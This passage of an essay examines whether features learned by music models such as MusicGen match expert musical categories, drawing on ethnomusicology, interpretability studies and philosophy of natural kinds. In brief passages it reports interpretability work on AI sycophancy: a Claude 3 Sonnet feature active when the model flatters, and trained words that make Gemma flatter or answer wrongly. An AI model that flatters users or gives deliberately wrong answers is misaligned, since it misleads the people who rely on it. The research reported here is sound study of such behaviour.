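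His argument about xylophones has a similar problem. Four Burmese xylophones had, on average, a scale of seven almost exactly equal steps, and he found the same scale at the same pitches on one xylophone from southern Africa and one from West Africa. He estimated that an octave contains about 70 distinguishable pitches, so he thought an accidental match unlikely. But moving a scale of seven equal steps up or down by a whole step produces the same pitches, so by his estimate the scale has only about ten distinguishable positions. A one-in-ten coincidence is not remarkable, particularly as he accepted that Thai xylophones, which have the same scale at different pitches, could also have reached Africa.

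The choice of instruments also helped the theory. Hornbostel recommended starting from the "best" examples, which he recognised by good workmanship, signs of long use and, above all, regular scales with constant intervals and perfect octaves. He considered these criteria objective and free of any hypothesis, but selecting for regular scales guaranteed that the chosen instruments would have them, whatever their makers intended. He also expected copies to drift from the original tuning over time. This is reasonable in itself, but it meant that any instrument that didn't fit the theory could be explained as a late copy, while those that fitted still counted as support.

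Hornbostel's information about the makers gave little support to the idea that they derived their scales from a generating interval. Travellers had told him that Melanesian makers set the length of each tube with a small stick and then tuned it by ear. On Bougainville, near Choiseul, powerful chiefs kept old panpipes as models, and people copied their tuning onto new instruments at festivals. People who copy a model can preserve a scale for centuries without deriving it from anything. In the same lecture, Hornbostel warned that the supposed principle behind a scale remains a hypothesis until someone has watched the makers tune their instruments. He knew the chain of fifths from European and Chinese theory, and he adopted it for Brazil and the Solomon Islands without such observations.

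An analyst with a trained SAE can repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because some of the SAE's thousands of features will probably resemble whatever pattern the analyst has in mind.

### Difference as an imposition

The Ghanaian music theorist Kofi Agawu rejects the idea that outsiders should keep Western concepts away from other people's music. He argues that Western scholars have exaggerated how different African music is, and that this does as much harm as assuming it is the same. Tenzer (2006), in the introduction *Analysis, Categorization, and Theory of Musics of the World*, quotes his complaint that they gave it "a magical or metaphysical essence that put it beyond analysis". Tenzer also reports the charge that neglecting to analyse African music was a form of racism. On this argument, analysing the music would bring it into international discussion and help African musicians publish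 their findings.

Agawu's best-known example is metre. In the 1950s the English missionary A. M. Jones transcribed the drumming of the Ewe people of Ghana with bar lines in different places for different instruments, as if the players were following several metres at once. Many writers came to regard such combinations of metres as typical of African rhythm. Agawu replies that the dancers' steps mark a single regular beat, which the drummers share, and that African musicians do not teach their music that way. The separate metres were an outsider's invention, and an ordinary Western time signature, 12/8 with four beats in each bar, describes what the musicians and dancers did better than Jones's elaborate notation.

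This argument is strong because it relies on the same kind of evidence that counted against Hornbostel, which is what people in the tradition do. It means that a researcher cannot decide whether a category fits by asking where it came from. It does not establish that Western categories fit African music in general, but Agawu does not need it to.

A fair test compares a model's features with several taxonomies at once. Suppose a feature carries no information about the major and minor keys that a Western analyst has assigned to a set of Turkish recordings, but carries 0.6 bits about their makams. The mismatch with the keys would then be evidence against the analyst's labels, unless the singer, instrument or recording session explained the link with makam. If the feature carried information about neither, the result would not particularly support the view that the analyst's categories are at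 fault. A match with the Western keys would be weak evidence that the keys suit the music, because a model can inherit Western categories from its design, as Singh and Arora's raga network did from its twelve-semitone input.

Tenzer, a composer who has worked in Bali and South India, defends cross-cultural analysis more broadly. He accepts that every analysis expresses an ideology, because analysts are products of their culture, and that analysis is a creative activity with only a slight claim to be scientific. But he argues that musical structure has objective properties, which anyone with enough training can perceive and which give listeners with different backgrounds something in common to discuss. He reports that when he talked to Balinese and South Indian musicians about structure, nobody objected. Some were politely uninterested, others were curious, and some immediately began to debate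 the details.

The musicians' willingness to talk is a good answer to the charge that analysis is disrespectful, but it is not evidence that a particular analysis is right, since people can enjoy discussing a mistaken theory. The debates over details are more useful, because a musician who disputes an analysis can show where it fails. Tenzer's own definition of analysis, as the meeting of a "hierarchy-seeking mind" with musical sound, also gives some reason for caution. A mind that seeks hierarchy is likely to find it, just as Hornbostel found a generating interval. Tenzer's safeguard is that the analyst has to learn the music, usually over many years and from people who play it, before judging which of its features matter and to whom.

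Insiders can be wrong too. Pace summarises a 1992 objection by the sociologist Martyn Hammersley that ethnographers often rely on what people say they do instead of observing what they do. Pace thinks some studies of Western classical musicians quote them at such length, and with so little analysis, that the result amounts to flattery. Insiders' categories may also come from a theory that performers learn but do not follow, as critics say of Hüseyin Sadettin Arel's theory of makam. So a mismatch between a model's features and expert labels does not by itself show which is at fault, whether the labels come from insiders or outsiders.

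### Names that always fit

Researchers who name a model's features seldom have the years of preparation that Tenzer asks for. They usually automate the work because there are thousands of features to describe, and the automated method can guarantee that every feature gets a familiar name.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes one such procedure for images. The researchers train a network to recognise broad labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and then look for finer ones, such as "contains onions", in the network's representations of each broad concept. In one version of the method, they sort these representations into clusters. They compare each cluster with the compatible entries in a fixed bank of concepts and name it after the entry with the highest ROC-AUC. There is no minimum score, so every cluster gets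 a name from the bank. The researchers treat clusters with the same name as duplicates and merge them.

For example, the ragas Bhupali and Deshkar use the same five notes, and musicians tell them apart by the notes they emphasise and the phrases they play. Suppose a model had learned to separate the two, but the bank contained only Western scales. Both clusters would probably match "major pentatonic" best, and the procedure would then merge them. The results would omit a distinction that the model had learned and that trained Hindustani musicians know, and nothing in the results would indicate the omission.

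The main version of the method, which finds concepts with SAEs, matches each concept in the bank to the feature with the highest ROC-AUC, but only if the score is above 0.7. Hill and colleagues leave unmatched features out of both the evaluation and the final model. This is better than forcing a name on them, but the published scores still describe only the features that resembled something in the bank. However, the researchers built the bank from known concepts that they had withheld during training, to test whether the method could recover them.

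For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers had no such bank. They had a program choose the best-fitting name for each discovered concept from 20,000 common English words. They then showed 20 participants images that the method had assigned to the concept. Participants agreed that an image showed the named thing in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. For randomly chosen images, they agreed in 0.9% of cases. The names are therefore far better than chance, but random images are a weak comparison. A name can roughly describe a picture's subject and still miss what the images in a group have in common.

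A language model can write a whole phrase instead of choosing a word, which makes its names more flexible but also more persuasive. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the risk that such a model will give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise. They used a language model to build a library of 33,732 concepts for training their own system. The language model attached short descriptive tags to about 44 million passages of text, a clustering program grouped the tags, and the language model named each group.

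To test the names, the researchers took 100 of the concepts and listed the words most strongly associated with each. They ranked every word by its lift:

lift(word, concept) = P(word | concept) / P(word).

A word that is ten times as common in passages about the concept as in the whole collection has a lift of 10. Nine people saw only these word lists. They named each concept themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% were scores of 4 or 5, meaning that the person recognised a concept. Another 27% were borderline, and in 17% the person judged the list incoherent or noisy.

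Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who or what had written each name, and nobody rated names they had written themselves. Some of the names were decoys that belonged to similar concepts.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Decoy: concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
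| Decoy: neighbour in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The language model did better than people at this task, and the decoys' low scores mean that the raters were not simply approving anything plausible. This is good evidence that the model's names are not generally empty. But the raters were judging names for lists of words, and a name can be the best one available for words that have little in common. A high rating for the name therefore does not establish that the group is a real concept. In the first part of the test, people could answer that a list made no sense, and they did so in about one response in six. Even for the lists that people had found least coherent, the language model's names scored 0.22 points higher than human ones.

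The test also concerns groups of text tags, not features inside a model, and the groups had already passed a filter. Madsen and colleagues had the language model score the coherence of each of the original 80,000 groups and discarded about 17,000 that scored too low. For English text, this probably removed mostly noise. The same filter could be harmful in music, because a language model that has read little about Carnatic ornaments may score a group of them as incoherent. It would be safer to play the clips to Carnatic musicians before any filtering or naming, and to let them answer, as the first group of raters could, that the clips have nothing in common.

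## The view that the feature is a new concept

If Carnatic musicians agree that a feature's clips have something in common but have no word for it, the feature may correspond to a real musical pattern that experts have never named. In their MusicGen study, Singh and colleagues give the most developed argument for this interpretation in music. They think that generative models have learned "implicit theories" of music from recordings. They argue that features matching traditional constructs such as chord progressions show how those categories can emerge from statistical regularities, while features that diverge from theory show the limits of existing frameworks and reveal patterns that theorists may have overlooked.

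Musicians have used patterns before theorists described them. Singh and colleagues cite the music theorist Robert Gjerdingen, who argues that eighteenth-century composers in the galant style relied on a stock of standard phrases. The composers learned these phrases by hearing and writing music, and scholars mostly described them afterwards. MusicGen also learned from examples. If it has a feature for an unnamed pattern that helps to predict music, the pattern might be like a galant phrase before anyone had catalogued it.

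However, MusicGen learned from recordings with written descriptions, so ordinary musical vocabulary may have influenced its features. Singh and colleagues gave the model music without text prompts to keep language out of their analysis, but this does not undo any influence the descriptions had during training.

### From 160,000 clips to 4,697 features

The researchers used about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long, to record activations at five layers of a small and a large version of MusicGen, from the second layer to one near the end. They trained four SAEs for each layer by combining two sizes (4 or 32 times as many features as the activation list has numbers) with two limits on how many features could be active at once (32 or 100). The 40 SAEs had about 1.1 million features in total.

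Most of these features were rarely active. Singh and colleagues kept a feature only if it was active in at least 1% and at most 25% of the validation tracks. This left 4,697 features, or about 0.4%. All but 170 came from the large model, and half came from a single SAE trained on its second layer. Some of the remaining features also represent the same pattern. For example, three SAEs trained on the same layer each had a feature for distorted rock.

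The upper limit is meant to remove features that respond to many unrelated things, but it probably also removes features for many basic concepts in music theory. A feature counts as active in a track if it responds at any moment, even for 20 milliseconds. Far more than a quarter of the tracks must contain a major chord or a steady beat, so a feature for either would exceed the limit. The familiar concepts that the study presents in detail are taiko drums, hardstyle techno, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos, none of which is a chord, a scale or a metre. Because the limit filters out the most common elements of music, the study provides little evidence about whether the model's treatment of harmony or rhythm differs from the textbooks.

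The lower limit is a problem for rare traditions. If Carnatic music made up 0.5% of the tracks, the filter would discard a feature that was active in every Carnatic track and no others. A feature for a single raga would be active in even fewer tracks. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to interpret features reliably, because a rare feature offers few examples. But it directs the search for new concepts towards patterns that are common in the collection, the ones experts have had the most opportunity to notice.

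A broader feature could pass the filter by covering several traditions. Singh and colleagues present one on the study's website, which they labelled by hand as "Non-Western Percussion". The model may have merged the drums of many cultures because its training data included little of each, or the filter may have removed narrower features for particular drums. The feature might also respond to something more specific that the researchers did not recognise. Percussionists from these traditions could probably narrow down the possibilities by listening to the clips.

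### Labels and steering

To label each feature, the researchers took the ten clips with the highest average activation. They estimated about 18 hours of listening for one SAE with 655 usable features, so they automated the labeling. They gave the ten clips in a row to Gemini Flash 1.5, a Google model that accepts audio, which produced tags, a name and a description. Separately, classifiers from the audio software Essentia suggested tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments.

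Gemini received whole clips, with no indication of when the feature was active. This works for a harpsichord feature, because the instrument usually plays throughout the clip. If a feature responded to a one-second ornament, Gemini would probably label it with whatever genre or instrument the clips happened to share.

Eighty people then checked labels for 400 features per method. Each participant listened to three clips for each of ten features, chose the best of several labels and rated their confidence out of 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. Each method had 40 participants who rated ten features each, so only one person appears to have rated each feature, and the study cannot measure whether listeners agreed with one another.

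The ratings also provide little evidence about new concepts. High confidence in an Essentia tag means that a familiar word describes the clips well. A feature with a new meaning and a feature with no meaning should both get low ratings. A comparison with clips that strongly activate random directions would have helped, since annotators in the BERT experiment found patterns for random directions about as often as for the model's own coordinates.

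Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model is generating music:

x′ = x + αβd,

where x is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction, β is the feature's strongest activation in its example clips, and α sets the strength of the steering. Singh and colleagues gave the large model the prompt "Simple melody" and generated music with α at 0 and at 1. They then used CLAP, a model that gives similar sounds similar lists of numbers, to compare the results with each feature's top ten clips. Steering brought the music closer to the clips for 268 of 1,071 features, or 25%. The figure for individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 35%.

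The researchers selected the 50 features that steered best for a listening test. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. Each set contained an example of the target sound, an unsteered clip, a clip steered with the feature, and a clip steered equally strongly in a random direction. Participants matched the feature-steered clip to the target in 66 of 100 cases, where guessing would give 33. They chose each of the other two clips 17 times. People can therefore hear the effect of these features, but they were the best 5% of those tested.

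### Four features without a textbook name

Singh and colleagues give four examples of coherent patterns that standard terminology does not fully describe. They labelled all four by hand.

The feature "Electronic Beeps and Boops" responds to a variety of synthetic tones and glitches. The researchers describe such sounds as central to electronic genres, and producers have many words for them, including "glitch", which is also the name of a genre. Harmony textbooks leave these sounds out because they cover notes and chords. The feature could still be informative if it grouped sounds that producers consider unrelated, but nothing in its description suggests that it does.

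"Single Instrument, Single Note" comes closer to being a new concept. This sustained-note feature has no counterpart among the expert categories, although musicians have words for particular uses of such a note, such as the long tones that wind players practise and the drone that continues beneath a melody. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may have detectors for basic units of musical texture. The feature may instead detect recordings of people tuning or demonstrating instruments, if the collection includes any. Researchers could check whether it also responds to a held note in the middle of a piece.

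The feature "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres" responds to bell sounds that beat, meaning their loudness rises and falls regularly. Two notes of nearly the same pitch beat at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies, so notes at 440 and 443 vibrations per second produce three beats per second. Western textbooks on harmony rarely discuss this effect, but it is prominent in the expert taxonomy of Balinese musicians, who call it *ombak* ("wave"). Balinese gamelan makers tune many instruments in pairs, one slightly higher than the other, to produce it.

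"Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano" responds to computer-controlled piano in pop ballads. MIDI stores music as instructions for playing notes. The feature seems to detect rigid quantisation, which places every note on an exact rhythmic grid, and compressed dynamics, which leave little difference between loud and soft. Producers know these effects well because they create them, often with a single command. The combination of an instrument, a production method and a mood is less familiar as a category. It may be a real style that a composer of background music would recognise at once. Or the three properties may often occur together in this collection, so that an SAE can represent them with one feature instead of three. If the feature stayed active when a pianist played the same ballad with natural timing and dynamics, quantisation would not be essential to it.

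The steering experiment used only the larger SAEs, so it did not test the beeps feature or the MIDI piano feature, which come from smaller ones. It therefore provides no evidence that the model uses these two features when it generates music.

Producers or instrument makers already know most of what these four features detect, and a few words are enough to describe the rest. The claim by Singh and colleagues that such patterns lack clear counterparts "in theory or language" is therefore too strong about language. The examples better support the study's more modest claim that probing would probably have missed these patterns, because few researchers would think to label thousands of clips for quantised piano.

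Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on similar grounds in *Position*, arguing that SAEs' poor record at detecting known concepts does not count against using them to discover unknown ones. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified in advance that it would answer the question. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. In music, one could ask which of MusicGen's features predict that a film editor will choose a track. Quantised piano might be a useful answer even though producers already understand it, but a discovery of this kind would not reveal a limit in anyone's taxonomy.

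The published examples may also be unrepresentative, because each one needs a label that readers can understand. A feature that nobody could describe would look much like noise and would be unlikely to appear in the paper. The paper may therefore leave out the features that differ most from existing concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words, or neologisms, both for a machine's versions of familiar concepts and for concepts that people lack. A good new word, such as their example "doomscroll", is general enough to be useful in many situations but specific enough to be informative. People can also combine a word with others, as in "houseboat", which is difficult to do with a paragraph of explanation.

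Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions slow communication and are hard to build on. For example, a musician could respond to a request for more *ombak* much faster than to an explanation of beat frequencies. This is a good reason to name a pattern that is already known to matter. It does not help establish that a pattern matters, because one can just as easily coin a word for a meaningless cluster.

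Another objection is that machine concepts will become more like human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the concepts of systems that outperform people to become less like human ones, because those systems may succeed by using concepts that people lack. Chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from such a system. But a chess player can test an unfamiliar concept by seeing whether it helps win games, and music has no equally clear measure of success.

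Hewitt and colleagues also developed a method, neologism learning, for adding a new word to a language model. The model represents every word (or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Researchers add one new word with its own embedding, e, and write prompts that contain it, such as a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind. They pair each prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ that has the intended property and a rejected response y⁻ that lacks it. Training then looks for

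the e that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻; θ, e),

where L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response, and θ stands for all the model's existing parameters. Only e changes. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In an early experiment, the researchers trained a new word for variety in Google's language model Gemma. When they repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly answered 5 or 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied.

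This word conveyed a human concept to the model. A discovered feature requires communication in the other direction, from the model to humans. The researchers tried this with a word for Gemma's own standard of quality, which they trained on the responses that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and some of the responses were refusals to answer. The difference is modest, although Gemma's strong tendency to give a score of 4 may have reduced it.

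Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven properties of a response, using 2,100 examples for each, and tried the words on 100 new questions. They then asked the model what each word meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the responses still had the property. In every case the score was

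(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour),

so 0% means that nothing changed and 100% means that the responses had the property as strongly as the training examples. The table gives five of the seven properties and the average for all seven.

| Property | New word | Full description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One-sentence answer | 98% | 98% | 86% |
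| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked almost as well as the words, even though the training examples never stated what the words meant. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word, so they were not entirely Gemma's own. Gemini could have picked up on the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers suspect that this happened with "like".

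Gemma included "lack" among its synonyms for the one-sentence word, though "lack" seems to have little to do with brevity. Yet when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. These words show that a description can control a model and still mislead people. Even if a description of a musical feature made a generator produce the right sound, researchers would still need to check what musicians imagined when they read it.

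People had chosen most of the properties in these experiments and could already name them. One new word, however, stood for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response, a property that is hard to describe in ordinary words. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The method can therefore capture a property that people would struggle to describe, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn it.

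MusicGen accepts text prompts, so researchers could train a new word on the clips for one of its features. Musicians could then request the same quality with, for example, a different instrument or a faster piece, and hear what stays the same. MusicGen cannot answer questions about the word, so another model would have to describe it.

### Whether a named cluster is a concept

The main objection to the new-concept view is that naming a cluster of similar clips does not make it a concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the model receives examples of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the model's performance on tasks that depend on the concept. Freiesleben finds that single units in image networks often do badly on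 the second condition. One network had 37 units linked to aeroplanes, but removing units in such networks reduced accuracy on individual classes by only about 8% on average.

SAE features are not single units, so they might do better. For MusicGen, however, the evidence on the first condition comes mainly from each feature's ten strongest clips, which do not show what the feature does at lower activations. Steering gives some evidence on the second condition, but only for features that steer successfully. Steering also shows only the effect of adding a feature, not of removing it.

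A feature may also stand for something other than a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and the same could be true of a model. The feature might then reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour. In MusicGen, the feature for single sustained notes could reflect how easy the next moment of sound is to predict, since a held note changes very little.

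Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, sets a higher standard. On the account Boge adopts, concepts contrast and combine with one another. An animal that has the concept of red must also have the concept of another colour, and concepts of two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as round and square, that it can combine with the colours. Boge argues that neural networks have only "functional concept proxies", which serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that concepts would not. By this standard, MusicGen's bell feature would be more like a concept if the model also distinguished steady bells from beating ones, and if steering could add beating to a flute sound. If the feature could only produce bells, it would be more like a stored sound.

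Singh and colleagues can accept much of this. They describe the features as raw material for a theory and propose that researchers treat them as hypotheses about musical structure to refine, confirm or reject. Hewitt and colleagues judge a new word by whether people can communicate something useful with it, and they acknowledge that usefulness does not guarantee that an explanation reflects the model's own concept. This caution seems right, given that Raez (2022) reviews the existing methods in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* and concludes that our ability to identify concepts inside networks is "severely limited".

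Boge also gives defenders of the view a stronger reply. A network might succeed by using reliable features of the data that no human has a concept for, which Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. People could then learn a new concept by studying the network even if the network lacks the concept, just as a meteorologist can learn about air pressure from a barometer. The objection therefore counts against claims about what MusicGen understands much more than against the claim that its features could teach musicians something.

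Even so, treating the features as hypotheses weakens the original claim. A feature that diverges from theory shows a limit of the theory only once someone has confirmed that the pattern is real and that the theory should include it. Gjerdingen could point to composers who had learned and reused the galant phrases. For a category that combines pop ballads, quantised piano and compressed dynamics, researchers would need similar evidence that musicians or listeners treat the combination as one thing.

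## The view that no single taxonomy is right

Whether the quantised piano of pop ballads counts as one category may depend on who is classifying it. A producer deciding how exact the timing should be might group it with rigidly timed drums, while a film editor who needs gentle background music might group it with slow guitar. On the view that no single taxonomy is right, both groupings are correct because they reflect different but real similarities, and a model that groups the music in another way may also be correct.

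Philosophers have mostly debated this idea with examples from the sciences. They call a category a natural kind if its boundaries come from the world and not from our way of describing it. Gold is a common example, because every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* calls a property like this, which is necessary and sufficient for membership, an essence. Musical categories rarely have one. No note or phrase occurs in all Baroque music and nowhere else, so a theory of musical categories cannot rely on essences.

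### Grue emeralds and fish forks

Goodman (1984) argues that a category can be wrong, even though only statements can be true or false. His example is an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second statement implies that any emerald still unexamined on that date is blue. Philosophers call "green" projectible, meaning that the cases we have seen are a good guide to new ones.

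Goodman's explanation, which he admits is oversimplified, is entrenchment. People have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue". He thinks the category is right because it is established, not the other way round.

The same problem arises with features. We can call a piece "majnor" if it dates from before 1850 and is in a major key, or if it is later and in a minor key. An analyst who has only clips of pieces from before 1850 cannot tell a feature for major keys from a feature for majnor pieces. A match between a feature and an expert category is therefore established only for the range of clips the analyst has checked.

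When a feature and an expert category disagree, entrenchment initially favours the expert category, because musicians have relied on it for longer. That could change if musicians adopted a category based on a model's features. But entrenchment is a weak standard on its own. Many writers came to rely on the idea that Ewe drummers follow several metres at once, even though it did not fit what the dancers were doing.

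Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, instead looks to causes for the difference. He contrasts the terms "gene" and "fish fork". Biologists use "gene" to explain and predict, so they have to revise its definition to fit what they discover. People rarely use "fish fork" to explain anything, so they can define it more or less as they like.

Boyd holds that many useful kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Members of an animal species share anatomy, physiology and behaviour, partly because they interbreed. An individual can lack some of these properties, and a population midway between two species may not clearly belong to either. Boyd thinks a definition should leave such borders vague, because new species evolve through intermediate populations and a sharp line would hide this.

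A raga could be a kind in this sense. Its notes, ornaments and typical phrases occur together because teachers pass them on together. The combination that MusicGen's piano feature detects could be one too, if many composers use the same software with the same default settings. It should then also appear in new recordings. A feature and an expert category that cut across each other can both be kinds if a mechanism supports each. For instance, teaching could hold a raga together, while studio habits could hold together a sound that cuts across ragas.

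Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that Boyd's theory leaves out many kinds that scientists use and includes some that scientists reject. They prefer to judge what they call a classificatory programme, which allows for scientists' different aims in classifying.

### Cedar wood and feedback loops

John Dupré's work centers on these different aims. In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) recalls disagreeing with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had assumed that all lemons share a genetic essence. Dupré owned a Meyer lemon tree, which is a cross between a citron and a mandarin–pomelo hybrid. Cooks call its fruit lemons, although not all lemons have the same ancestry or genes. Similarly, carpenters use "cedar" for several rot-resistant woods, which may come from true cedars, a juniper or a cypress.

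Dupré concludes that classification is always relative to a purpose. He calls his position promiscuous realism because there are many overlapping ways to divide things up, but the categories still reflect properties that things actually have. Knowing that a plank is cedar, for example, helps to predict how it will behave. Even within biology, scientists use more than two dozen concepts of species. Dupré treats the question of whether there is a single right scheme as a matter of evidence, and in *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), a reply to a critic, he accepted that biologists could one day converge on a single concept but considered it unlikely.

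If Dupré is right, a mismatch between a feature and an expert category is no more an error than the difference between what carpenters and botanists call cedar. The carpenter's category is valuable because it predicts something carpenters care about, and a feature that differs from the expert category needs a similar use to be valuable.

Ian Hacking has a different concern. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomes the theory of property clusters but resists treating human kinds as natural kinds. People who learn how others classify them may change how they see themselves and what they do. Musicians can respond to labels in the same way. Suppose a streaming service used MusicGen's piano feature to select tracks for a popular playlist. Composers who wanted to be on it would write more music of that kind, and a loose combination of properties might turn into a genre. The mismatch between the feature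 and the experts' list of genres would then disappear, even though the feature had not revealed a genre in the original recordings.

Boyd replies that this influence is an ordinary causal process, so researchers can study it like any other. He adds that today's classifications cannot change the past. So if a musical category is meant to describe how people played before anyone named it, researchers can check for it in recordings older than the name. The musicians on those recordings had their own labels, however, and may have responded to them.

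### Whether melodies come in types

Scholars often sort melodies by contour, the pattern of rises and falls in pitch. Researchers use these categories to look for features common to music everywhere. One proposal, the melodic arch hypothesis, is that phrases tend to fall, or rise and then fall, perhaps because falling endings are easier to sing.

The existing typologies do not agree. In 1918 Frances Densmore sorted songs of the Lakota, a people of the North American plains, into five classes, each represented by one model song. In 1976 Charles Adams classified melodies by the order of their first, last, highest and lowest notes, which gives 15 types. David Huron's typology of 1996 is simpler and better known. Most later researchers use a version that compares the average pitch of each third of a phrase. The average can rise, fall or stay level from the first third to the second, and again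 from the second to the last, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 types. For example, a phrase that rises and then falls is "convex", and one that stays level and then falls is "horizontal-descending".

Cornelissen, Zuidema and colleagues (2026), in *Melodic contour does not cluster*, asked whether phrases form types at all. They require at a minimum that types correspond to clusters in the data, and they illustrate this with tempo. The distribution of tempos in songs by the Maidu, a people of California, has several peaks, so it makes sense to call the songs slow, medium or perhaps fast. The tempos of songs by the Nuu-chah-nulth, from the Pacific coast of Canada, show no clear separation, so the same labels would divide them at arbitrary points.

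To detect such peaks, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test. Let F(x) be the proportion of songs with a tempo of x or less, and let G be the closest curve to F that a distribution with a single peak could produce. The dip is the largest gap between them:

dip = the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

A large dip is evidence of more than one peak. The result was significant for the Maidu songs (p < 0.001) but not for the Nuu-chah-nulth songs (p ≈ 0.08).

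The researchers applied the test to the distances between pairs of contours, because a contour is not a single number. If phrases form clusters, two phrases from the same cluster should be close together and two from different clusters far apart. With five clusters of equal size, about 20% of pairs would be close and 80% far apart, so the distribution of distances should have at least two peaks.

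The phrases came from nine collections: two of German folk songs (1,700 and 704 songs), one of 152 songs from Nova Scotia, three of Chinese folk songs, and three of different genres of Gregorian chant, the medieval singing of the Catholic Church. The researchers stretched or compressed each phrase to 50 pitches equally spaced in time. They also took random segments of melody that tended to cross phrase boundaries, to see whether any types were specific to phrases.

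### A test that failed at first

Cornelissen and colleagues first checked the test on artificial melodies. They generated these one note at a time, with the same probabilities of moving from one pitch to another as in the real phrases, which gave a data set with no obvious clusters. They then made a second data set with five clusters by keeping only the melodies closest to five well-separated centres.

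The test missed the five clusters when the researchers used ordinary (Euclidean) distance, with a p-value of about 1. If they had gone straight to the folk songs, they would have got a negative result whether or not clusters existed. They got the right answer for both data sets only after reducing each contour to ten numbers with UMAP, a program designed to preserve the structure of data in fewer dimensions.

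The improved test found no convincing evidence of clusters in the real phrases. The researchers repeated it with three measures of distance and eight ways of representing pitch, including the raw notes, the notes relative to the tonic and the intervals between successive notes. Apparent clusters emerged only with the interval representation, which also produced them in the unclustered artificial melodies. UMAP sometimes shows clusters where there are none, which makes a negative result more convincing.

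The researchers found no convincing evidence of types in phrases with more than five and fewer than about 15 notes, which make up most phrases. They did find such evidence in shorter phrases and sometimes in longer ones. The result for short phrases is unsurprising, since four notes can form only a few shapes.

The study is strong evidence against sharply separate types in these collections, but weaker evidence against overlapping ones. The artificial clusters were easy to detect because they were compact, equal in size and far apart. A rare type would also be hard to detect, since if it made up 5% of phrases, about 90% of pairs would not include it. The study also does not test Densmore's classes directly, because she sorted whole Lakota songs, not phrases from European or Chinese ones.

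The requirement that types match clusters, for which Cornelissen and colleagues cite the linguist Matthew Spike, is also open to question. *Fifty shades of grue* (Spike, 2020) responds to the claim that language has no natural kinds. In a talk, *Do nouns and verbs exist?*, Spike accepts fuzzy categories as long as their properties cluster fairly consistently and help to explain and predict. He argues that nouns, verbs and other such categories meet this standard across languages. A contour type might also meet it if it predicted something other than contour. Densmore's classes apparently sometimes shared a social function, which a test that looks only at pitch would not detect.

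### The tolerance in Huron's typology

If phrases vary continuously, the data do not determine where to divide them into types. Huron's typology, for example, compares the average pitches of the thirds of a phrase. These are almost never identical, so the analyst has to decide how close two of them must be to count as level. Huron did not report the tolerance he used, and a later study used 0.2 semitones without giving a reason.

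A phrase's middle third might average 1 semitone above its first third, and its last third 4 semitones below the middle. With a tolerance of 0.2 semitones, the phrase rises and then falls, so it is convex. With a tolerance of 1.4 semitones, the first two thirds count as level, so it is horizontal-descending.

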